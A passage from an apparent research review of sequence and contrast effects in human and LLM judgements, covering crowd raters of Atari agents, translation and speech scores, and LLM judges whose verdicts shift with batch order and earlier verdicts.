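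- **Loan officers in India.** In a field experiment, experienced officers reviewed real past applications in random order. Their decisions did not affect any actual loan, and they had no quota, which makes this the best-controlled of the three settings. The tendency to alternate was weaker when they earned more for accurate decisions, and when they spent longer on an application.
- **Baseball umpires.** An umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone, and cameras record where it went. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, even when the analysis controlled for the pitch's location. The effect doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone. Umpires might have been trying to treat both teams equally after a doubtful call, but the effect was at least as strong after obvious calls.

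Slow drift in leniency can't explain this alternation. With few decisions per person, comparing each one with that person's overall average could have created some of the alternation by arithmetic alone, so the researchers controlled for recent decisions instead. The previous decision still mattered when they held constant the share of "yes" decisions among the last five, which makes a self-imposed quota less likely.

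Contrast is the most serious alternative explanation to the gambler's fallacy. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues tested whether an excellent case lowered the next one's chances more than a barely successful case did. For asylum and loans it did not, once they took the previous decision into account. Decision-makers were also more likely to switch after two identical decisions in a row, and both results favour the gambler's fallacy. Umpires also apply a fixed strike zone, which should not move because the last pitch was good. But a study that measures case quality poorly may miss contrast, and in a later version of the paper Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule it out.

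Radbruch and Schiprowski ran similar tests on interviews and got the opposite results. The previous candidate's quality still mattered after they controlled for the interviewer's vote on that candidate, and two "yes" votes in a row had no more effect than one. At the consulting company, a previous candidate with strong cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's cognitive score more than one with strong social skills did. A general feeling that a weak candidate was due would probably have lowered the score equally in both cases. Interviewers therefore seem to compare each candidate with the previous one, while judges and loan officers seem to expect positive and negative decisions to alternate.

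Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the share of decisions that the effect reverses:

2ba(1 − a)

Here a is the overall share of "yes" decisions, and b is how much a previous "yes" lowers the chance that the next decision is "yes". If half of all decisions are "yes" and b is 0.1, the effect reverses 5% of decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that it reverses up to 2% of decisions for asylum judges, and up to 9% for loan officers whose pay did not depend on accuracy and who approved a moderate share of applications. With the figures from Radbruch and Schiprowski, the formula gives about 2.6% for the scholarship interviews and 5.4% for the consulting company.

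## Studies of people rating AI agents and machine-made text and speech

People who rate AI outputs are often crowd workers with little training, and they may score a hundred items in a row. Few researchers have tested them for sequence effects. The most direct experiments date from 2020 and concern AI agents that play video games.

### Atari agents

In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran six randomised trials with 900 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also simulated how such ratings would affect an agent in training.

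In each trial, 150 workers watched two videos of an agent playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second video, the target, always showed a middling agent with about half the score of a leading one. The first video, assigned at random, showed a weak agent with about 10% of the leading agent's score, an agent as good as the leading one, or, for the control group, another middling agent. In most trials the researchers hid the game score, and they gave no guidelines on what counted as good play.

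They then excluded workers who had answered questions about the task wrongly, which left 31 to 41 people in each group. The workers answered these questions before seeing any video, so the exclusions are unlikely to have biased the comparison.

The third and last columns of the table give probabilities calculated from the published test statistics. The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen worker who saw the weak agent first rated the middling agent higher than a randomly chosen control worker did, with a tie counted as half. The last column gives the chance that a worker who saw the strong agent first rated the middling agent lower than a control worker did. If the first video had no influence, both figures would be about 50%.

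| Trial | Workers (weak, middling, strong agent first) | Higher after a weak agent | Lower after a strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32, 38, 34 | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 41, 34, 40 | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 31, 36, 32 | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, score visible | 41, 37, 35 | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, target after 60% of training | 38, 40, 34 | 63% | 64% |
| Pong, target after 80% of training | 39, 39, 37 | 56% | 55% |

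All the differences are in the direction of contrast. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, 66% corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations from the control group. That shift is in one direction only, so the gap between ratings after a weak agent and after a strong one would be about twice as large. The typical gap in the experiments with doctors was 0.6 standard deviations.

The control group is a flawed baseline because Ramesh and colleagues used its ratings of the first video, whereas the other groups rated the target second. If people rate second videos higher, the effect of the weak agent would look too large and the effect of the strong agent too small. Comparing the weak and strong groups with each other avoids this problem. They report that comparison for the trial with a visible score, where a worker who had seen the weak agent gave the higher rating 78% of the time.

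Some of the reported p-values are also too small for the statistics reported with them. For Beam Rider ratings made after seeing a strong agent, the reported value is p < 0.0001, but the test statistic and group sizes imply a value closer to 0.03 or 0.05. The main finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because the effect appears in three games and in both directions.

Workers who saw the score had an objective standard, but they still rated an agent higher after seeing a weak one. The drop in ratings after a strong agent was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so showing the score may have limited the contrast effect in that direction.

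The effect was weakest when the target agent had completed 80% of its training. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that workers could hardly tell this agent from the strong one. That would explain why the strong agent had little influence, but not why the weak agent also had little, since the difference between it and the target was then at its widest. Perhaps a good target's rating is already too near the top of the scale to rise much. But in Breakout, control workers gave the middling agent an average of 4.06 out of 5, and the weak agent still raised its rating. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the weaker result may partly be chance.

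The strong agent averaged only 0.44 points more than the middling one in Breakout, compared with 1.87 points more in Pong, but it lowered the next rating by about as much in both games. This doesn't fit the medical and interview evidence, in which contrast came mainly from large gaps in quality.

Ramesh and colleagues assigned the first video at random, so a worker's generous mood can't explain the results. But each person rated only two performances of the same game, which encourages direct comparison. The trials also can't show whether the effect would last through fifty more videos.

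### Labels and scores for single sentences

Longer sequences were the subject of an earlier analysis by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. They reanalysed datasets that crowd workers had already labelled, using the equation

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁·Y(t−1) + b₂·G(t) + error

Y(t) is the worker's label or score for item t, and G(t) is the best available estimate of the right answer, usually from experts. If workers judge each item on its own, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

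Two of the tasks had only two possible labels. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. Among all workers, b₁ was not significant for either task (−0.10 and +0.20). Some workers had given every item the same label, presumably to finish quickly. Without them, b₁ was −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. At these values, if a worker would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing a label, having just used it lowers that chance to about 45% in the first task and 38% in the second.

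Removing workers who never switch labels could by itself make the rest look prone to alternate, but Mathur and colleagues found similar values (−0.17 and −0.57) when they instead selected workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time.

The alternation looks more like the gambler's fallacy than ordinary contrast. One pair of sentences isn't better or worse than another, so it is unclear how contrast with one pair would affect the judgment of the next. Mathur and colleagues leave both explanations open. The closest equivalent in rating AI outputs is a run of pass/fail verdicts.

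Scores for machine translations moved the other way. Workers rated English translations of Spanish news sentences in batches of 100, using a slider from 0 to 100 to score how well each preserved the original meaning. b₁ was +0.030 for good workers, +0.037 for moderate ones and +0.192 for those who failed the quality checks. Among good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, which suggests that they settled on a scale as they worked. Workers who failed the checks showed no such improvement.

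These coefficients may miss part of the effect. Everyone who worked on a batch saw the translations in the same order, and the estimate of true quality was the average of at least 15 workers' scores. If a poor translation made the next one look worse to everybody, it also lowered the estimate of the next one's true quality. So b₁ mostly reflects the tendency of a worker who was more generous than others on one sentence to be more generous on the next, which a spell of leniency would also produce.

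A second comparison avoids this by leaving out the estimate of true quality. Mathur and colleagues divided the translations into three groups by whether the previous translation had received a low, middling or high score. Translations that followed a high score were rated an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low one. When the researchers first averaged 15 workers' scores, the difference was still 0.12.

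Averaging the ratings of 15 people mostly cancels out each person's lenient spells, so the remaining 0.12 suggests that the previous translation influenced everyone in the same direction. Good translations may instead have followed good ones by chance, because each batch had only one random order. The difference is statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but only a second order could rule that out.

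Because the order was random, such shifts should nearly cancel out in a translation system's average score, but the scores of individual sentences remain biased. This is a problem for anyone training an automatic metric on those sentence scores. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

They found no reliable effect in a third kind of task, where workers rated headlines for anger, joy and other emotions. Among workers who agreed reasonably well with the experts, b₁ was −0.01. Workers gave each headline seven ratings, so six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next, which may have weakened any influence of one on the next.

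### Opening items and drift over a batch

Mathur and colleagues studied the effect of the item just before, while Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, asked whether the first few items influence the rest. Their annotators scored food reviews from 1 to 5 for how positive the reviewer was. Scores were lower overall when the batch opened with the three most positive reviews, and higher when it opened with the two most negative. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, a word that usually suggests assimilation, but the scores moved away from the opening items, which is a contrast effect.

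The evidence is weaker than it looks because the opening reviews came from the same set of 20 as the others. If the 20 reviews deserve an average score of 3, removing three that deserve a 5 leaves an average of 2.65, while removing two that deserve a 1 instead leaves 3.22. Scores of the remaining reviews would then differ in the reported direction even if the opening reviews had no influence. Toker and colleagues don't say whether they compared only the reviews that both groups scored later. They got nearly the same averages on two recruitment platforms, but a difference in the mix of reviews would also show up on both.

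Other groups saw the reviews in random order, and their average error was 19% larger for the first five reviews than for the last five. This is consistent with the improvement in the translation scores and with the calibration account.

Labels can also drift over a longer batch. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 judgements of whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, made by 908 annotators who each received 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom.

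This is a serial-position effect, and the data can't show whether contrast contributed. All 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so each tweet always had the same neighbours. The fixed order also makes the decline less certain than suggested by the published standard errors, which treat every judgement as independent. If a few especially hateful tweets landed early in their batches by chance, 15 people would label each of them as hateful. If two people's labels for the same tweet correlate at 0.4, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times as large, and the decline would no longer be significant for hate speech and would be only just significant for offensive language.

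In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, one of two annotators rescoring 250 texts after four months noticed a contrast effect. Most of these were texts on which the original annotators had disagreed sharply. The two annotators' new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. A change in the surrounding texts could explain some of that inconsistency, but disputed texts are hard to score in any order. The order of the full set of 1,000 texts differed between annotators, so the project could properly test for contrast effects if the survey software kept a record of the orders.

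### Speech tests and the mix of systems

The overall quality of a batch can affect an item's score, as can what came just before it. Tests of synthetic speech provide the clearest evidence of this from machine-made material. Listeners usually rate short recordings one at a time from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and researchers report the average as a mean opinion score.

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale even if all the recordings are good. This is called range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it by narrowing the range of systems that listeners heard. They started with an existing test of 187 systems, in which 304 listeners had heard the whole range. They then ran four new tests, limited to the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems in the original ranking, with 200 new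 listeners who each took part in only one test.

The largest drop in a system's score was 1.28 points, in the narrowest test, which included only the top 11 systems. In the other three tests, the largest drops were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. None of the top 11 systems' recordings had received a 1 in the original test, but many did in the narrowest one. That test was especially demanding because five of the 11 "systems" were recordings of real people.

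Range–frequency theory predicts this kind of loss, since a system near the top of a wide range becomes the worst in a narrow one. But listeners in the narrow tests still chose high scores more often than low ones. If only the items in the test had mattered, the worst system would always have fallen to the bottom of the scale. Listeners seem to have kept some sense of how bad synthetic speech can be, even though the narrow tests included no bad examples.

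Part of the loss may have other causes. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the systems by their original scores, so those that had scored high by luck would probably have fallen in any new test. But each original score averaged 304 ratings, so luck should explain only about a tenth of a point. The new listeners were also all native English speakers, who may judge English more strictly. Comparing the new tests with each other avoids that problem. The system that lost 1.28 points among the top 11 lost 0.89 among the top 23, so narrowing the range further lowered its score by about another 0.4 points.

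Narrow tests can also distinguish better between good systems. Among the same top 11, the original test found statistically significant differences between two of the 55 possible pairs, and the narrowest test found them between 25. The number of ratings per system was similar (304 and 384), so the larger sample explains little of this. In the wide test, bad systems took up most of the scale, leaving the good ones close together near the top. The ranking also changed: the rank correlation between the top 11's original scores and their new ones fell from 0.83 in the test of 93 systems to 0.31 in the test of 11, although the original test had not reliably separated the systems that changed order.

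Cooper and Yamagishi review earlier speech research that found the same downward shift. When researchers retested three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones, the old systems scored a full point lower but kept their order. In another type of test, scores depended on whether the other samples were mostly good or mostly poor, even though listeners always had the same reference recordings.

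Scores from different years are hard to compare. The speech system Tacotron 2 received 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The tests had different listeners and sentences, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from comparison with better systems. The same problem could affect chatbots. If a company rates each new model only alongside other recent models, its average score may stay flat while the answers improve.

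### Comparing chatbot answers

There appears to be no published trial that randomly varied what people saw before they rated or compared answers from language models. Existing data can't easily fill the gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets normally contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time, but not what the rater had seen earlier. The paper proposes stress and fatigue as a source of bias, without testing this, but a study of contrast effects would need the same missing records.

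Researchers who collect ratings often shuffle the items as a precaution. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people scored 209 recorded sessions in different random orders so that they would not all tire at the same points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people scored model answers in random orders, with about a week between sessions that used different scales. Shuffling spreads the influence of neighbouring items across the whole set, but it doesn't show how large that influence is.

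*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the recent large trial closest to this question, found no effect of early suggestions on how people judged later ones. In the trial, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions in random order, four of them wrong.

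The opening made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones. With so many participants, even a fairly small lasting effect should have been visible. But the analysis pooled all seven later judgements, so an effect that lasted only one item could have gone unnoticed. People could also look up the right answers in a table, so they had less need to compare each number with the last one than they would if they were judging whether an explanation was clear.

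People's judgements of chatbot answers are often unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" cases. These results suggest which judgements would be easiest to shift, though neither shows that earlier items caused the inconsistency.

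Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference datasets should include checks on whether people answer consistently when asked at a different time, in different words or in a different order. In the data they examined, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown how much of the inconsistency comes from neighbouring items, but such checks could help show this.

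The Atari trials are a reasonable guide to the likely direction of the effect when someone scores several answers to the same prompt in a row. The workers rated whole performances on a short scale without detailed criteria, much as many people rate chatbot answers. The experiments with doctors also found contrast for longer and more complicated performances, so complexity alone is unlikely to prevent it. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because the weak Atari agent scored about a fifth as much as the middling one, whereas answers from two current chatbots may differ only in a detail. Consecutive prompts are also usually about different things, and interviewers showed less contrast between dissimilar candidates.

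The translation study used longer sequences and real machine output, so it is more like everyday annotation. But a worker can judge a single sentence in seconds, and rating quickly with a slider may encourage people to stay near their last score. Someone who spends ten minutes checking a proof has more to go on than the last score. The small assimilation among good workers therefore doesn't show that raters of long answers will also assimilate.

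In pairwise comparison, both answers follow the same earlier items. If an excellent answer to the previous prompt makes both look half a point worse, the choice between them stays the same. To change the choice, an earlier item would have to affect one answer more than the other, for example by drawing attention to a fault that only one of them has. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that when annotators had to check outputs for a list of errors, their overall quality scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of annotators who hadn't seen the list. An earlier answer with a glaring factual error might likewise make a rater more alert to factual errors in the next pair.

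A direct test would give everyone the same target answers and randomly vary the quality of the answers shown before them. With one score per person, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group, ten times as many as in the Atari trials. For a pairwise choice, detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 independent judgements in each group.

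## Experiments on language models that grade many items together

When an LLM judge grades a whole batch in one prompt, each verdict can depend on the other items and on the verdicts the model has already written. For the item in position t of a batch of k, the model computes

P(y(t) | x(1), …, x(k), y(1), …, y(t−1))

Here the x's are the texts of the items and the y's are the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar call their influences the text channel and the verdict channel. These roughly match the two influences on human ratings, the previous item's quality and its score. But a model that receives the whole batch at once can also be influenced by the texts of items further down the list, which a person scoring answers one by one would not have read yet.

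### Lower scores after better documents

Search engine developers often use LLM judges to rate how relevant documents are to a query. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 20 pairs of document batches for each of ten queries. Both batches in a pair ended with the same documents in the same order, all with an official relevance grade of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. One batch opened with highly relevant documents (grade 3) and the other with irrelevant ones (grade 0). The model scored each batch in one answer.

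The table shows how much higher the final documents scored after an irrelevant opening than after a highly relevant one, so a positive number means contrast. Each figure is an average of the published results for the ten queries.

| Model | 4 opening, 4 final documents | 4 opening, 8 final | 8 opening, 8 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.59 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
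| Llama 2 13B | +0.39 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.39 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the opening documents seem to set the threshold for what counts as relevant. They cite a 2013 study that found an effect in the same direction in human assessors. The effect was large in the two OpenAI models. With four opening and four final documents, GPT-4o gave the final documents an average score of 1.67 after an irrelevant opening and 1.08 after a highly relevant one.

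Llama 2 70B showed contrast only in the shortest batches. It showed slight assimilation in the longest batches, but this was barely significant (p = 0.049) and may be due to chance. The direction of the effect also depended on the query. For a question about how Medicare defines mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o scored the final documents higher after four highly relevant documents (1.37 against 1.21), but lower after eight (1.80 against 1.97).

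Like many of the essay experiments, this one had no neutral opening, so it can't separate the influence of the good documents from that of the poor ones. The model's own scores for the opening documents were also part of its input, so the experiment measures only the net effect of the documents and those scores.

A similar pattern appears when items are batched at random. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026), two models decided whether each of 6,642 scientific papers belonged in one of five literature reviews. The models saw each title and abstract either alone or in a random batch of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% for GPT-5-mini.

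Batching raised the share of papers Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where relevant papers were rare (3% to 17%), and lowered it by 25 points in the review where 53% were relevant. Contrast would produce this pattern, because a borderline paper looks better among nineteen irrelevant papers than among ten good ones. GPT-5-mini's share also fell in the balanced review (by 11 points) and rose in one of the others (by 6), but barely changed in the remaining three.

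However, the reviews also differed in topic and criteria, and only one had a high share of relevant papers. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move towards including a middling share of papers. When they added the true share to the batched prompts, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed.

### How often a new batch changes the decision

Xie and Alanwar measured how much random batching changes a model's verdicts. They used three tasks with 2,000 items each: judging how harmful social media comments are, grading short science answers against a reference answer, and guessing a customer's star rating from their review. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 4, Granite and GLM-4 families, graded every item alone and in batches of 25. The batched grading was repeated for three random divisions of the items.

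Moving harmful comments and science answers to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of pass/fail decisions. Almost any alteration to a prompt would change some decisions, so Xie and Alanwar also renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The most disruptive of these tests changed 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer than new batches changed.

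Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier, but new batches still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. That was 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the most disruptive control changed.

These changes hardly affected accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. A grader can keep the same error rate while making different errors. If it misgrades 25% of items in each of two batches, the flip rate can range from zero, if the same items are wrong both times, to 50%, if the errors never overlap.

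AUROC also doesn't reflect a general change in strictness, because it depends only on how the model ranks the items. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

Star ratings were much more stable. A new batch changed the written rating for 16% to 21% of reviews but changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions, because most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the pass mark. The task is easy for these models, whose AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks.

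A model's confidence only partly predicts which verdicts will stay the same from one batch to another. On the two harder tasks, verdicts flipped between batches 14% to 38% of the time for items the model had graded with low confidence when it saw them alone, and 6% to 21% of the time for items it had graded with high confidence. Using smaller batches also helps only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made when each item was graded alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items.

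### Why small shifts in scores change many decisions

Suppose each pass/fail decision comes from an underlying score that the model compares with a pass mark. If the batch typically moves scores by 0.1 points, only items within roughly 0.1 points of the pass mark are likely to flip. Doubling the typical shift about doubles the number of such items, but it quadruples the variance, which is the square of the typical shift. The number of flips therefore grows with the square root of the variance that the batch adds.

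Xie and Alanwar derive this for normally distributed scores. If half of all items pass and the batch accounts for a share D of the variance in scores, the flip rate between two random batches is

arccos(1 − D)/π

When D = 0.01, meaning the batch effect explains 1% of the variation in scores, this gives 4.5%, or about one changed decision in 22. When D = 0.10, it gives 14.4%. By the same relationship, averaging an item's scores over four independent batches cuts the variance from batching to a quarter but only about halves the number of changed decisions.

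The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the batch matters equally for every item. It still predicted several patterns in the decisions that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it, usually to within a percentage point.

### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things for an item: which other items share the prompt (membership), the order of those items, and the item's own place in the list (its slot). Xie and Alanwar separated their effects by changing some while keeping others fixed. The table gives average flip rates for the five smaller models on harmful comments and science answers.

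| What changed | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 10.8% |
| Order and slot | 13.6% |
| Order and membership | 13.1% |
| Order, slot and membership | 14.8% |

Reordering the same neighbours causes 73% as many flips as a completely new batch (10.8/14.8). When order and slot have already changed, changing which neighbours are in the batch adds 1.2 points, or 8% of the new-batch total. Changing the item's slot adds 12%, calculated the same way. The remaining 7% comes from combinations of these changes, such as a neighbour that matters only when the item appears late in the list.

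These shares understate the role of membership because, with the square root, whatever changes first causes most of the flips and further changes add few. Membership accounts for 11% to 22% of the variance that batching adds to the underlying scores, based on the runs that estimated this share most precisely. Order and slot still account for most of the rest.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, got a similar result with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to pick out relevant documents. They put one relevant document into 30 batches and recorded whether the model picked it. They first repeated the same batch, then shuffled its order, and finally also replaced the other documents. In batches of ten, shuffling accounted for 36% of the variance and replacing the other documents for about 9%. The rest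 came from randomness in the model's output. Xie and Alanwar largely avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable output. In batches of two, the share from shuffling fell to 16%.

Neighbours can also influence a verdict by supplying information. Huang, Madala and colleagues give the example of a question about the ecological role of sea otters. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp forests is relevant, but this is much easier to see if another passage in the batch explains that otters eat urchins. That relevant neighbour would raise the verdict on the urchin passage, which looks like assimilation even though the model is using the extra information sensibly.

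Order also matters for training data. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models score several answers to a prompt together and then select one chosen and one rejected answer, as developers do when they build preference pairs. Across random orders of the same answers, an untrained Qwen3-4B selected a different pair 88% of the time, and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, did so 49% of the time.

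Close scores explain part of this, since a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly equal answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same score to both answers in nearly half of all pairs, so GPT-5.4's figure depended heavily on the rule for breaking ties. It rose from 49% to 85% when ties went to whichever answer appeared first.

Frohmann and colleagues also found that ranking quality was a poor guide to stability. They trained five versions of a model that ranked documents almost equally well, then used a cutoff score to decide which documents to keep. When they reordered the documents, the overlap between the sets that a version kept ranged from 66% for the least stable version to 84% for the most stable. The most stable version was penalised during training whenever a document's score differed between two orders. This training also made the chosen and rejected pair change less often, but the pair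 still changed in 66% of cases.

### Editing the texts and the earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the other items in a batch affect a model's verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already given them. They stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item, edited what came before, and let it continue. On harmful comments and science answers, swapping in the verdicts from a batch with different neighbours, while keeping the texts, changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Swapping in the other batch's texts, while keeping the verdicts, changed 9% to 26%.

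Swapping both the texts and the verdicts changed 9% to 22%, so the two influences overlap. Part of the effect of swapping only one may also come from the mismatch this created between texts and verdicts. The models tended to be less certain when, for example, a verdict of "harmless" accompanied a comment that they would have called harmful.

The content of the earlier verdicts affected the model's decisions. Lowering all of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, whereas shuffling them changed 5% to 19%. Replacing them with the verdicts the model gave the same neighbours when it graded them alone changed only 2% to 12%. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether lower earlier verdicts lowered or raised the target's verdict.

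Differences between positions also suggest that earlier verdicts influence later ones. Xie and Alanwar found that reordering an item's neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, where the model has not yet written any verdict, and 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots they examined.

But batching can change decisions even when no verdicts are visible in the context. In earlier work on Chinese video comments, Xie and Alanwar used a commercial moderation model that gives a separate answer for each comment but uses the surrounding comments as context. Grading comments in batches of 16 instead of alone changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two datasets. Repeating the same batches changed less than 2%.

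### Voting over several orders

Xie and Alanwar tested whether grading the same batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict reduces flips, as it should if order causes most of them. They compared the majority verdicts on the same item in two batches with different neighbours. After three orders, 71% to 76% of the original flips remained, compared with 60% to 69% after five and 52% to 60% after nine. Using nine orders requires nine times as much grading as using one.

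Voting over orders cannot remove the influence of membership, because an item has the same neighbours in every order. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with unlimited votes, 4.5% to 8.9% of all items would still get different decisions in the two batches. Majority voting also removes the influence of order slowly, because it treats an item that barely passed the same as one that passed easily. Even if membership had no influence, nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

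Taking a majority vote over batches with new neighbours removes more of the randomness, but it doesn't restore the verdicts the model gives to items graded alone. The majority verdict over fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for a single batch. Batching therefore also shifts the verdicts on some items consistently.

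When the verdict on an item graded alone differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the verdict on the item alone can't be assumed correct.

### Long histories of "yes" and "no"

Random batches show how much verdicts change but not in which direction. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the earlier verdicts deliberately. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 question-and-answer turns. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The main experiment used 75,898 calls to the models.

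Temkit's published figures show contrast, although Temkit concludes that models shift towards the prevailing verdict (assimilation). Its bias score is the probability of a target answer after the history minus its probability without a history. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories, so a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less likely.

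| History | Average bias score | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | +10.7 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | −0.097 | +9.7 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points |

All three histories made "yes" more common, but the increase was largest after mostly-"no" histories. "Yes" was about 6 percentage points more common after these than after mostly-"yes" histories, so the results combine a contrast effect with a general shift towards "yes".

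Examples of the raw answers support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, called five harsh comments inappropriate in all ten attempts when it saw them alone. It called all five appropriate in all ten attempts after mostly-"no" histories, and each comment received a bias score of −1.00. In a separate test on code, the same model's probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.13 after both kinds of one-sided history. These checks cover only one model, but they fit the definition of the score and contradict the stated conclusion.

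The overall average of −0.052 is not evidence of assimilation either. It pools three kinds of history, two of which have "no" as the target. A model that answered "yes" 10 percentage points more often after all three kinds would average about −0.033. The main comparison between models uses the same pooled score, so it can't show which models are less affected by the prevailing verdict.

The contrast was greater on borderline items. In Temkit's statistical model, "yes" answers to items Temkit classed as ambiguous rose by about 21 points after mostly-"no" histories and by about 4 points after mostly-"yes" ones. Shifts were also larger on items that a model had answered inconsistently when shown no history. The average bias score was −0.127 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for items that always got the same answer. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size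 of the shift, but chance inflates this figure. With ten attempts per condition, an item with a 50% chance of "yes" would show a sizeable shift even if the history had no effect.

Longer histories did not produce larger shifts, and five turns shifted answers about as much as fifty. This held for both kinds of one-sided history, so the difference between their effects did not grow noticeably with length. Temkit also placed five one-sided turns at the start, at the end or spread throughout a history of fifty turns, and found nearly the same shift each time. But the other 45 turns were balanced, and balanced histories also shift answers, so without a comparison with fifty balanced turns, it is unclear whether the five one-sided turns made any difference.

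In another test, three models graded 21 items in one conversation, ordered from best to worst. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit attributes this to a self-reinforcing bias, but an unbiased judge would also reject more items as they got worse.

The verdicts in the histories were correct, so a mostly-"no" history also contained mostly bad items. The increase in "yes" answers could come from comparison with those items, or from a tendency to alternate answers, as in the gambler's fallacy.

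### Judges that see an earlier score

The clearest assimilation occurs when the prompt contains an earlier score for the same item. Such prompts are common when a model revises its work until a judge accepts it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

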